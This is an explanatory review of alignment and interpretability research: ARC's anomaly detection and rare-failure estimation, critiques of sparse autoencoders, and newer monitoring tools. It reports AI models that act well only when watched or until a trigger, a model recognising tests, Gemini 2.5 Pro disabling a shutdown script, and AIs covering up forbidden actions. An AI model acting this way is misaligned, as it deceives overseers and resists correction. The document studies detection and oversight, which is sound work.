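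This is mechanistic anomaly detection. It looks for unusual ways of processing an input, even if the input itself looks normal, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. Let $f(x)$ be the prediction of interest, such as whether the diamond will appear safe, and $\mathbb{E}[f]$ its average over the trusted cases. For a new case $x^*$, the method estimates how much of the difference $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the normal reasons. This would address ELK indirectly, because people would learn that the diamond looks safe for a new reason and could then reject the plan, though they wouldn't learn everything the model knows about the diamond.

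ARC hoped that the same method would expose an AI that behaves well in training only to gain people's trust. Such an AI might answer accurately in training and falsely later, and its decision to start lying would be a new reason for its answers.

ARC wants heuristic explanations, which make a result unsurprising without proving it. For example, mathematicians have a heuristic argument that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. They know how quickly primes become rarer, and if primes are otherwise scattered as though at random, the pairs should never stop. ARC wanted to express arguments like this in a formal language and apply them to neural networks. An explanation might be as large as the network, but no person would have to understand it, because a program would use it.

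The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the plan into three steps: define what counts as an explanation, find explanations for important behaviour, and check whether a new case fits them. ARC expected significant progress on the first and third steps within six months. It had no simple argument that the second step would be tractable, and called that step a natural candidate for the main technical risk. Yet it planned to spend closer to 30% than 70% of its research on finding explanations.

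ARC started with the definition because nobody can search for an explanation without first saying what one is, though this order could look like streetlighting. With a definition, a computer might be able to build up the explanation while it trained the model, using a similar amount of compute. ARC itself raised the worry that it was only moving the hard part of alignment into the step it hadn't solved. It replied that a precise search problem would be an advance even if the search turned out to be too hard.

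By the time the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, it had stopped pursuing most of the approaches in the 2021 report. It had become less optimistic about those methods but considered the problem no less important.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

ARC also wanted to use explanations for low-probability estimation, which means estimating how likely a model is to do something catastrophic when the chance is too small to show up in tests. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. To catch it by ordinary testing, people would have to write documents that convincingly seem to come from 2032, and a capable model might spot the inconsistencies. Hilton suggests filling in doubtful details at random, such as the name of the president, so that some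 combination might convince the model. Nobody would need to find that combination, because the method would use the model's internals to identify conditions that together lead to disaster and estimate how often they would occur. Developers could then train the model to bring the estimate down.

*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, 2025) shows how many test runs this could save. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of all three is $10^{-18}$, so testers would need roughly $10^{18}$ runs to see the catastrophe once. If they know about the three conditions, they can estimate each probability separately and multiply them, which takes about three million runs.

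Low-probability estimation doesn't solve ELK by itself. It needs a catastrophe detector, a program that recognises a disaster from the model's output. An AI that can fool the cameras in the vault may be able to fool the detector too, so ARC's plan also needed anomaly detection to identify disasters that look like successes.

In the first experiments, Hilton and Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, used language models with one to four layers and picked an arbitrary word as the "catastrophe". The model's chance of choosing that word was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true chance with a billion runs, but gave each estimation method only enough computing power for about 100,000. The best method inspired by ARC's ideas did better than simple random sampling but worse than importance sampling, which steers towards inputs that make the rare event more likely and then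 corrects for this. The ARC-inspired method used only the network's last hidden layer, so the experiments hardly tested the idea of understanding the network's structure, but they gave no support for the larger plan either.

### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked on theory at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025, and left after becoming very sceptical that the agenda could work. In 2025, Matolcsi published three essays describing the obstacles in detail. ARC supported the writing and pointed its readers to the essays. Matolcsi admitted to never having fully understood what Christiano and Xu had in mind, so some of the objections may not apply to their ideas.

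Matolcsi's biggest worry about finding explanations was that some behaviour has no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text does, and the deeper reasons are in American history. ARC's method would have to take such facts as given. But if it also took as given that a model behaves nicely whenever people ask it to, it would fail to detect a model that was only pretending.

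The method would also need a criterion for what to explain. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but hasn't connected the two. A method that rewards deep explanations might use all its resources rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity and never reach the part of the model that could be involved in deception. Presumably it should explain only what the model itself understands, but Matolcsi doubted that anyone could define what a model understands.

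The main objection in Matolcsi (2025), *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, is that the method could raise false alarms. A thief might attack the vault with a swarm of tiny robots, which never appeared in the trusted cases, and the AI might shoot them down with a swarm of its own. The diamond would still be there, but not for the usual reason, so the method could raise an alarm even though nothing was wrong. Matolcsi feared that even a new type of drill would trigger a false alarm, while colleagues expected this only in stranger situations. They couldn't settle the disagreement because they had no working algorithm.

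ARC's proposed remedy was to look for signs of half-finished tampering. If an AI has tampered with two cameras and we delete half of its actions, one camera may show the diamond and the other an empty stand. If we delete half the actions of an honest AI, the thief may get the diamond, but the cameras will still agree. Matolcsi thought this was clever but pointed to cases where it fails. If a thief is attacking the cameras and an honest AI is defending them, deleting half of the AI's actions will also make the cameras disagree. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

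Low-probability estimation has the opposite difficulty, that a real danger may add almost nothing to the estimated risk. Matolcsi (2025), *Low Probability Estimation*, uses an old example of Christiano's, an AI that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048. Any set of test inputs would have at most an astronomically small probability of containing those factors. The estimated risk would be just as small, and the signal for training it away would be lost in noise. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by describing inputs by a property, such as being the factors of a particular number, without having to produce any, but Matolcsi knew of no worked-out proposal for doing so.

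Correlations in the real world are a further problem. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a message is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each trait appears in two of every 10,000 messages. If the traits are independent, all three appear together in about eight of every trillion messages. But unkind messages may be untrue more often than others, and studying the model alone can't show how often.

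Matolcsi put the chance of the ambitious plan working at roughly zero, and recalled that people at ARC usually said 10% to 20%. The near-zero estimate wasn't purely technical. Matolcsi wrote that with so much at stake, any higher figure would have created pressure to keep working at ARC.

In the comments, one defender argued that a good measure of explanations might separate facts to memorise from rules to work out, since training already does this without anyone specifying which is which. The reply was that training only has to improve performance, whereas an explanation has to reveal scheming even when the scheming doesn't affect performance.

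An ARC researcher defended a more limited goal, a theory of heuristic explanations good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks, arguing that it would probably be useful for something even if the rest of the plan changed. At first the researcher wanted to leave facts like "Obama" for later. After more discussion, they conceded that Matolcsi was basically right and that no realistic use in alignment could avoid such facts.

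### Competing with random sampling

During 2025 ARC reorganised its work around a clearer test. Its explanations should let a program predict a network's average behaviour at least as well as running the network on random inputs. Neyman considered this a significant step forward, because ARC previously had no benchmark for deciding whether its methods were good enough.

ARC calls the conjecture that this is always possible the Matching Sampling Principle. Let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$, where $x$ is a random input and $c$ picks out a question about the network. For every type of network there should be an estimator $G$, and for every set of weights an explanation $\pi$ of about the same length as the weights, such that for any $\varepsilon > 0$

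$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \leq \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

The left side is the estimator's average squared error. The right side is the error expected from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs, and the estimator may take only about as long as those runs. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it has to be as accurate as the average of 10,000 runs in a similar time. The question $c$ is random because otherwise the explanation could contain the answer.

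The estimator must also be mechanistic, a requirement that ARC can't yet define formally. Roughly, it can't assume that unchecked cases resemble checked ones without an explanation of why they would. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, and a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0. The estimator then checks 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. Sampling would put the average at 1. Without an explanation that covers the other inputs, a mechanistic estimator would keep its estimate of 0 for them and put the average at about 0.0001. This caution matters because a deceptive AI would behave well in exactly the cases that people check.

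In May 2026 ARC published an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights more efficiently than sampling does (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*). The algorithm never runs an input through the network. It starts from the known distribution of inputs and calculates summary statistics for each layer in turn: the average activity of each unit, how pairs of units vary together and, for more accuracy, similar statistics for larger groups. The average activity in the last layer is the estimate.

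For a network with a fixed number of layers, each $n$ units wide, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$ once the required error is small enough, so its advantage grows with the width. The proof covers the average over random weights and assumes a convenient type of unit. In experiments with a more common type, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithm beat sampling over a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events, which is encouraging for low-probability estimation.

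But a network with random weights has no learned structure to explain, so the estimator works without an explanation, and the step that ARC had called its main technical risk never arises. In late 2025, Neyman reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, on a two-layer network in which only the second layer had been trained.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) started with the easier case, but it had said in advance how the work was supposed to carry over to trained networks. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC's Michael Winer acknowledged that ARC didn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem that involved finding structure and using it. He wrote that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". Setting itself that test suggests that ARC wasn't just looking for an easy problem.

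### ARC's bets in 2026

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. Someone who had just come back to ARC, evidently Christiano, then posted a new reply under Matolcsi's first essay, saying that ARC now had much clearer answers on what to explain.

A year earlier, ARC had expected to accept some facts about a model's calculations without explanation, for example that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. Christiano had found this worrying, because ARC might then have to accept "the model tells the truth" without explanation too. ARC now aims to explain everything inside a purely computational system such as a chess program. It accepts facts without explanation only when they come from outside data, and even then it prefers the simplest ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, whereas "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself.

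Christiano also thought that ARC no longer had to choose which behaviour to explain. A network with a trillion parameters would get one explanation of about the same size, covering whatever structure it had learned. The estimator would handle the remaining detail by running longer on each question.

Christiano called these answers bolder and more falsifiable, and was glad that ARC would now succeed or fail faster. They do make the plan easier to test, but they also require it to achieve more, as Christiano accepted. If ARC can't explain a chess program's behaviour, it can no longer say that no explanation exists. The reply didn't address false alarms, and Matolcsi, who no longer followed ARC's work closely, didn't continue the argument.

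ARC had planned to return to the original question about the diamond through anomaly detection, but that work was mostly "on the back burner". Winer wrote that nobody had turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and doubted that anyone at ARC could spell out how it would work. ARC had also spent little time on real-world data, although Winer thought that this had become a set of definite technical questions. Meanwhile, ARC had opened a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks.

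Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI made its researchers' work obsolete. The 50% estimate from 2021 isn't directly comparable, because it was the chance that a solution to ELK exists, regardless of who finds it or when. Christiano thought existing methods had a 20% to 30% chance of breaking down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he now presented the agenda as the best backup if they did. He thought it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but gave less than even odds that finding them is tractable. If ARC was going to fail, he saw a significant chance that it would know within six to twelve months.

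## Why did researchers lower their hopes for sparse autoencoders?

ARC wants explanations of neural networks that a program can use, even if no person could follow them, whereas most interpretability researchers wanted explanations that people could read. From late 2023, many of them worked on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which describe a model's internal activity using a few learned features. By December 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both stopped treating complete reverse-engineering of a model as their main goal.

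### How an SAE works

As a language model processes text, each layer produces thousands of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). These numbers are the model's internal activity. Early attempts at the obvious approach, interpreting one unit (or neuron) at a time, were discouraging. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons.

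Researchers use an SAE to pull the combinations apart. Let $x$ be the activity at one token. Each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $d_i$, which is a pattern of activity, and the SAE calculates from $x$ a strength $f_i \geq 0$ for it. It then rebuilds the activity by adding up the active features, so that (leaving out a constant) $\hat{x} = \sum_i f_i d_i$. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

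$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose a model has two neurons but represents three topics. French has the direction $(1, 0)$, cooking has $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and law has $(-0.5, -0.87)$. A text strongly about cooking produces the activity $(-1, 1.73)$. The first neuron would also be at −1 for a text strongly about law, so it doesn't stand for any one topic. An SAE that has learned the three directions can rebuild the activity exactly as cooking at strength 2. Cooking at 3, French at 1 and law at 1 would give the same activity, because equal amounts of the three topics cancel out. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the first description and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the first.

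The penalty also has a cost. Cooking at 1.95 gives a slightly lower total loss than the correct value of 2, and the SAE would leave out altogether a topic with a true strength below 0.05. An SAE therefore discards faint information by design. (DeepMind's SAEs pay a fixed charge for each active feature instead of a charge for total strength, but this also removes features that improve the reconstruction too little.)

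Training a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. Afterwards, a person or another language model reads the passages where a feature is most active and describes the feature.

### What the early results promised

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* and Cunningham and colleagues' "Sparse autoencoders find highly interpretable features in language models" made the method popular in autumn 2023. Reading neurons directly looked hopeless by comparison. According to Cammarata, the median neuron of a small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability in Anthropic's study, and a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

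During 2024 researchers applied SAEs to the largest models, published collections with millions of features, and proposed a series of improved designs, but they had much less evidence that the features were useful. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found only a few studies in which SAEs helped with a practical task. In one, features helped researchers find and remove a bias in a classifier. In another, switching features off worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for search patterns). Each study examined a single example, and not all compared SAEs with strong baselines.

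The DeepMind team later explained that it took up SAEs as "a potential path to an interpretable representation of any activation", which would have made much other work far easier. This reason concerns the importance of SAEs rather than their tractability. The team wrote it after SAEs had disappointed, but it fits what people believed in 2023, when superposition seemed to have ruled out the easier approach of interpreting individual neurons. Tractability did help in one respect, since anyone with enough computing power can try to lower an SAE's loss.

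### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of whether SAEs were worth the effort. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with something as ambitious as detecting deception, they should already make some useful task easier. They chose the task of recognising when a user wants help with something harmful, because its results could be measured, other people cared about it, and it seemed to suit SAEs.

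Users often disguise such requests with a jailbreak, wording that tricks a model into complying. The researchers took harmful and harmless requests from public collections and added jailbreaks to some of the harmful ones. They also made some harmful-looking requests innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. This gave them 4,046 training examples and 1,014 similar ones for checking. Another 3,850 were out of distribution, meaning they differed systematically from the training examples. These came from other collections and used different jailbreaks and innocent rewordings, such as asking the model to repeat the text in capitals.

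Smith and colleagues ran the examples through Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model, and trained two kinds of classifier on its internal activity. A linear probe learns from labelled examples to detect one property. It multiplies each number in that activity by a learned weight and adds up the results. An SAE probe does the same with the strengths of one or a few features. They expected linear probes to do better on familiar examples and SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar ones, because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts should have less chance to pick up accidental patterns.

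Each probe's score was the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen harmful request above a harmless one. The linear probes scored 1.0 on the training and checking examples and 0.999 out of distribution. Probes that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. Probes with about 20 features could, and they did nearly as well as the linear probes on similar examples, but they were clearly worse out of distribution, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

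The team suspected that its SAEs were at a disadvantage because it had trained them on ordinary text instead of chatbot conversations. Fine-tuning them on conversations closed only about half the gap to the linear probes, and training new SAEs entirely on conversations did no better. The researchers also trained linear probes on SAE reconstructions of the model's activity. Compared with probes trained on the original activity, these performed only 0.0018 worse on examples similar to their training data but 0.048 worse out of distribution. The SAEs had therefore discarded information that the probes needed mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

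The features did help the researchers find faults in their data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers found that only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the main comparison. The linear probes would presumably have learned the same patterns, so part of their success came from a clean-up that the SAEs made possible.

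Smith and colleagues gave two possible explanations for the test results. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the concepts a model uses, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly on this task. Or the concepts may be there but current SAEs may learn them poorly, which better training could fix. The results didn't show which explanation was right, and the team said they wouldn't have justified a change of direction on their own. The team gave SAE research a lower priority because of the wider lack of clear successes. It expected SAEs to remain useful in some situations but not to transform the field, and suspected that the field had invested too much in them.

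### Gains that vanished against better baselines

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, on 113 datasets. Some tasks were simple, such as detecting whether a text mentions a living room, and others were subtle, such as judging whether a headline made the front page. The researchers tested whether someone who already had five ordinary kinds of classifier would get better results with SAE probes as another option. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on one set of examples and then measured its performance on another, to guard against the optimizer's curse.

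The practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then tested harder conditions, in which a few meaningful features might be an advantage. They cut the training examples to as few as two, made one answer much rarer than the other, and mislabeled up to half of the examples. SAEs brought no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. On eight datasets where the test examples differed systematically from the training examples, SAE probes often did worse than an ordinary linear probe.

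Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting misuse of biology. They used a single dataset, and their SAE probe used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues first compared probes that read only the last token, then let the SAE probe use the whole text, and finally gave the baseline a good way to use the whole text too.

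| What the probes could read | Datasets on which the SAE probe won |
|---|---|
| Last token only, for both | 2.2% |
| Whole text for the SAE probe, last token for the baseline | 19.6% |
| Last token or whole text, for both | 8.7% |

Most of the apparent gain came from reading more of the text. One SAE feature also led the researchers to notice that a well-known grammar dataset contained many wrong labels, and another showed them that AI-written texts in a different dataset were more likely to end with a full stop. They later found that an ordinary linear probe could have led them to both findings. However, on the mislabelled sentences, the grammar feature was right considerably more often than a probe trained on the faulty labels.

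Smith and colleagues cited further negative results. Farrell and colleagues had found SAEs less effective than simpler methods at making a model forget information about bioweapons. Wu and colleagues had reported that SAEs performed poorly at steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that linear probes were better than SAE probes at detecting deception.

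These studies aren't fully independent. Of the people who worked on the DeepMind test, Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda also worked on the 113-dataset study, and Arthur Conmy also worked on the study of forgetting. But members of this group had designed some of the most widely used SAEs and had good reason to want them to succeed, which makes their negative results more credible.

DeepMind notes that SAEs do seem to be better at recognising personal information in text, but they still lose when all the text is in English. Kantamneni and colleagues add that even perfectly correct features might give a probe only a mild advantage, so poor probing results don't prove that the features are wrong.

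### Why the earlier measures had misled

Nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so researchers couldn't check an SAE's features against one. Instead, they compared SAEs by reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. Kantamneni and colleagues describe such measures as "tractable to optimize for" but not necessarily a guide to understanding. When they tested eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, the newer ones did slightly better at probing, but the difference could have been due to chance.

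Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) acknowledges that the team couldn't tell what a lower reconstruction error meant. Perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful but was never realistic, and nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. The team felt it had learned little in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether SAEs could be useful, and thought it would have progressed much faster by measuring them on practical tasks.

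Individual features could mislead too, because people name them after the passages where they are most active. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that scored 0.99 at detecting mentions of living rooms in English texts, but 0.64 when they translated the texts into French. The feature mostly stood for an English phrase rather than the concept it had seemed to represent. Another feature identified Italian things almost perfectly, although it had been automatically labeled as responding to the names of researchers and scientific authors.

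Average scores for interpretability had a similar weakness. For example, an SAE might have 100,000 features for a model whose activity at each token consists of 4,000 numbers. If 96,000 features each responded to one particular pair of words and the other 4,000 copied the activity, the SAE would reconstruct the activity perfectly and 96% of its features would be easy to explain, yet we would learn almost nothing about the model from it. This SAE would be easy to detect because it isn't sparse, but real SAEs also had features that were active on a large share of tokens and made little sense. Smith and colleagues therefore recommended giving more weight to features that are active more often. They also changed the sparsity penalty, which removed most of the features that were active on a large share of tokens and increased reconstruction error only slightly.

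Researchers may have chosen SAEs for their importance, but they then spent much of their effort on lowering reconstruction error, which they knew how to do. This resembles streetlighting within an agenda. At DeepMind it lasted about a year and a half. The team stopped even though it could have kept lowering the error, which suggests that its members cared about more than visible progress.

### DeepMind's pragmatic programme

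Under DeepMind's new approach, researchers start with a problem that has to be handled well on the way to human-level AI, preferably one where their experience with the insides of models gives them an advantage. They then choose a proxy task, which they can measure on today's models and which should track progress on the real problem. They try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model directly, reading its written reasoning or training a linear probe, and develop more complicated ones only if these fail.

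The DeepMind team's main example is Anthropic's safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had stopped misbehaving in the company's tests, apparently because it had learned to recognise them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its internal activity that represented being tested, and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers found the best direction by comparing the model's activity on just two prompts. SAEs did no better, although the DeepMind team would have expected them to make this kind of steering easier. The team acknowledges that subtracting the direction could have caused some of the misbehaviour instead of revealing it, but doesn't think that happened here.

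In another project, DeepMind's researchers studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. They read the model's written reasoning, without needing access to its internal activity, and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it clearly that shutdown came first, it always complied.

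The programme now requires researchers to state how success on a task would bring them closer to the real goal, which corrects the mistake the team made with SAEs. The team tests a proxy by asking whether succeeding at it would make them believe they had made progress. The team also warns that any proxy fails if people optimise for it too hard. For example, a lie detector that recognises only explicit statements of an intention to lie could get a perfect score and still miss every strategic deception.

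But tractability still strongly influences which problems researchers attempt. In the safety test example, DeepMind says it is "more tractable" to stop models from behaving differently when tested than to evaluate alignment as a whole. It recommends exploring an idea for about two weeks, extending this at most once, and moving on if no proxy task confirms progress. In Cotton-Barratt's model, work that needs between one week and 1,000 weeks has a 10% chance of succeeding within two weeks and a 20% chance within four. DeepMind's rule is less strict than these figures suggest, because it requires only an early sign of progress and lets researchers try another approach to the same problem. But it would still stop many projects that take a long time to produce anything measurable.

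The team also usually advises waiting when the available proxies are very poor. Its example is detecting deception in models that reason in internal activity instead of words, which it calls extremely important but hard to study before such models exist. This may be sensible, but it means an important problem can go unstudied because it is currently hard to measure.

One commenter on DeepMind's post objected that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have explained in advance how their theories would change the world. DeepMind partly agrees and wants some researchers to work this way, but it thinks too many already do because they enjoy it. A forum post called *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that judging interpretability against methods that don't look inside a model rewards winning the comparison rather than producing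 understanding. This is a real danger when understanding is the aim, but it's hard to see how else to test a claim that a method makes models safer.

### The case for continuing to reverse-engineer models

Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, summed up Nanda's view by saying that the most ambitious vision of the field was "probably dead". DeepMind was milder in its own statement, saying that complete reverse-engineering still looks far out of reach but could work with more time and investment, and that it should be one of several approaches.

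Despite the success of linear probes, researchers still need something more ambitious, because a probe needs labelled examples. People could label harmful requests reliably, but in ELK nobody can label the cases that matter, so a probe could turn out to be a human simulator. Probes also find only what someone has thought to look for. Researchers hoped that SAEs would reveal things nobody expected, and sometimes they did. In one DeepMind project, researchers studying false statements by models came across features that showed whether a model recognised the person or thing it was asked about. When they altered these features, the model began inventing facts about unknown subjects or refusing to answer simple questions about familiar ones.

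DeepMind's team thinks that clear structure drives most of a network's behaviour, alongside a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and that interpretability has succeeded with the structure but hardly touched the tail. The team is content to ignore the tail, or to put limits on its effects, if that is enough to be useful. But a catastrophe could depend on a rare combination of conditions, as in the cases that ARC wants to estimate, and researchers who only partly understand the network may miss it.

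A surprising argument for ambitious work is that researchers may have given up on neurons too early. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its best evidence for superposition. In the image model that supplied the classic examples, design flaws overloaded the later layers, and weak tools made those layers look even harder to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the model's size and training data unchanged, Cammarata could easily interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer, where almost none had been interpretable before.

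Cammarata reports something similar for language models. In preliminary checks of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neurons had one main function (counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately), about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Much of the apparent confusion came from neurons that had developed from one meaning to a related one. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

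If this is right, researchers adopted SAEs partly because of a false belief about the alternative. That wouldn't make the choice a mistake, because the evidence they had in 2023 supported that belief, and Cammarata drew the same conclusion from it. The new figures also call for some caution, because they depend on how strictly one defines a single job. Knowing what each neuron responds to is also far from knowing how neurons work together.

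Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful for safety. Neurons selected without any further training steered open models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find behaviours that other researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. Neurons detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, the baseline that had also beaten SAEs. Unlike SAEs, though, neurons can be used without first training a large dictionary.

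### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. On December 3, 2026, shortly before the 2027 target that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had set for interpretability, the team announced that it had substantially changed its priorities over the past year. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within six to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and how training shapes them.

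Many of the reasons concern needs that have become more urgent. One is the need to monitor a model's internal activity. People can currently supervise a model partly by reading its written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

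AI systems have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To find the causes, investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and Lindsey's team has put considerable effort into such investigations. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment before problems appear.

The update also gives reasons based on the research itself. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Of these reasons, only the difficulty counts against the original agenda. The urgent needs would have drawn researchers away even if reverse-engineering had been going well, and the tractability of the new tools is a reason to prefer them however well the old ones worked. Anthropic already bases monitors for models in use on such tools,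 though Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

### Turning internal activity into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced a method that replaces the SAE's list of features with ordinary sentences. One copy of the model describes a piece of internal activity in words, and another copy tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the method, like an SAE, needs no labels for what the activity means. The sentences can also express ideas that aren't on any fixed list.

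Descriptions from this method helped Anthropic audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had become fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker, which led researchers to training data with questions translated into English but answers left in Russian. On a test in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents given the descriptions found the cause of the misalignment more often than agents using other methods, and could do so without seeing the training data.

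The researchers also checked whether the descriptions reflect what drives the model's behaviour. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the description of its activity mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the line. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted the description back into activity and used the difference in activity to steer the model. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and in those cases the model wrote about a mouse or a house instead.

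The descriptions can contain false details, which is a serious weakness. If a text mentions a historical dynasty, the description may name a king who doesn't appear in it. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Researchers can check a claim about the text by reading it, but they have no such check for a claim that the model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could only show that such claims are more common in tests than in real use, and become rarer when a test is more realistic.

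The training objective also deserves some suspicion after what happened with SAEs, because it is again reconstruction. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activity and 1 means perfect reconstruction, the method reaches 0.6 to 0.8. It already reaches 0.3 to 0.4 after its initial training, which teaches the describing copy to summarize the preceding text. A fluent summary of what the model has read can therefore account for part of the score without revealing how the model interpreted it. The descriptions do become more informative as training continues, and the researchers tested them on practical tasks from the start, which SAE researchers mostly didn't do in 2023.

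Other tools give shorter readings. The Jacobian lens measures how small changes in a model's internal activity would affect later processing, and averages this over many texts. It uses this average to read out the concepts the model represents at each layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by grouping similar activity and discarding groups that gave poor readings. In their tests, the new version better revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

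### Where researchers still use SAEs

Researchers still regularly use SAEs to explore behaviour that nobody has explained yet. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, call them a valuable tool at Anthropic for characterising safety-relevant model behaviour. Researchers there typically start with a conversation in which a model did something worrying and look for features that were active in it, such as those for distress or awareness of being tested. They can then use those features to monitor other conversations or trace how the behaviour arose.

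This is still awkward in practice, because even a short conversation can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about grammar or particular words. Der and colleagues tried averaging the model's activity over a whole message before training the SAE. In one example, a model gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic, while the new SAE's strongest feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the new features as a full description of a message 77% of the time. The new features were less useful for identifying which of ten messages they came from, with a success rate of 74% compared with 95% for the ordinary features.

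## What became of OpenAI's four-year plan and other dated goals?

Few alignment agendas come with a deadline, so it's hard to say when one has fallen short. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 5, 2023) set a clear deadline, with the goal to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". The company used "superintelligence" to mean AI much smarter than people, which it thought could arrive within the decade. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem, and formed a new team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment.

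### Building a researcher first

The team didn't plan to align a superintelligence directly. It wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, run it with vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align more and more capable systems. To trust this first researcher, the team would need:

- a training signal for tasks that people can't judge well, from scalable oversight and from research on how models generalise beyond the examples people can check
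- ways to validate the result, by automatically searching for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal activity
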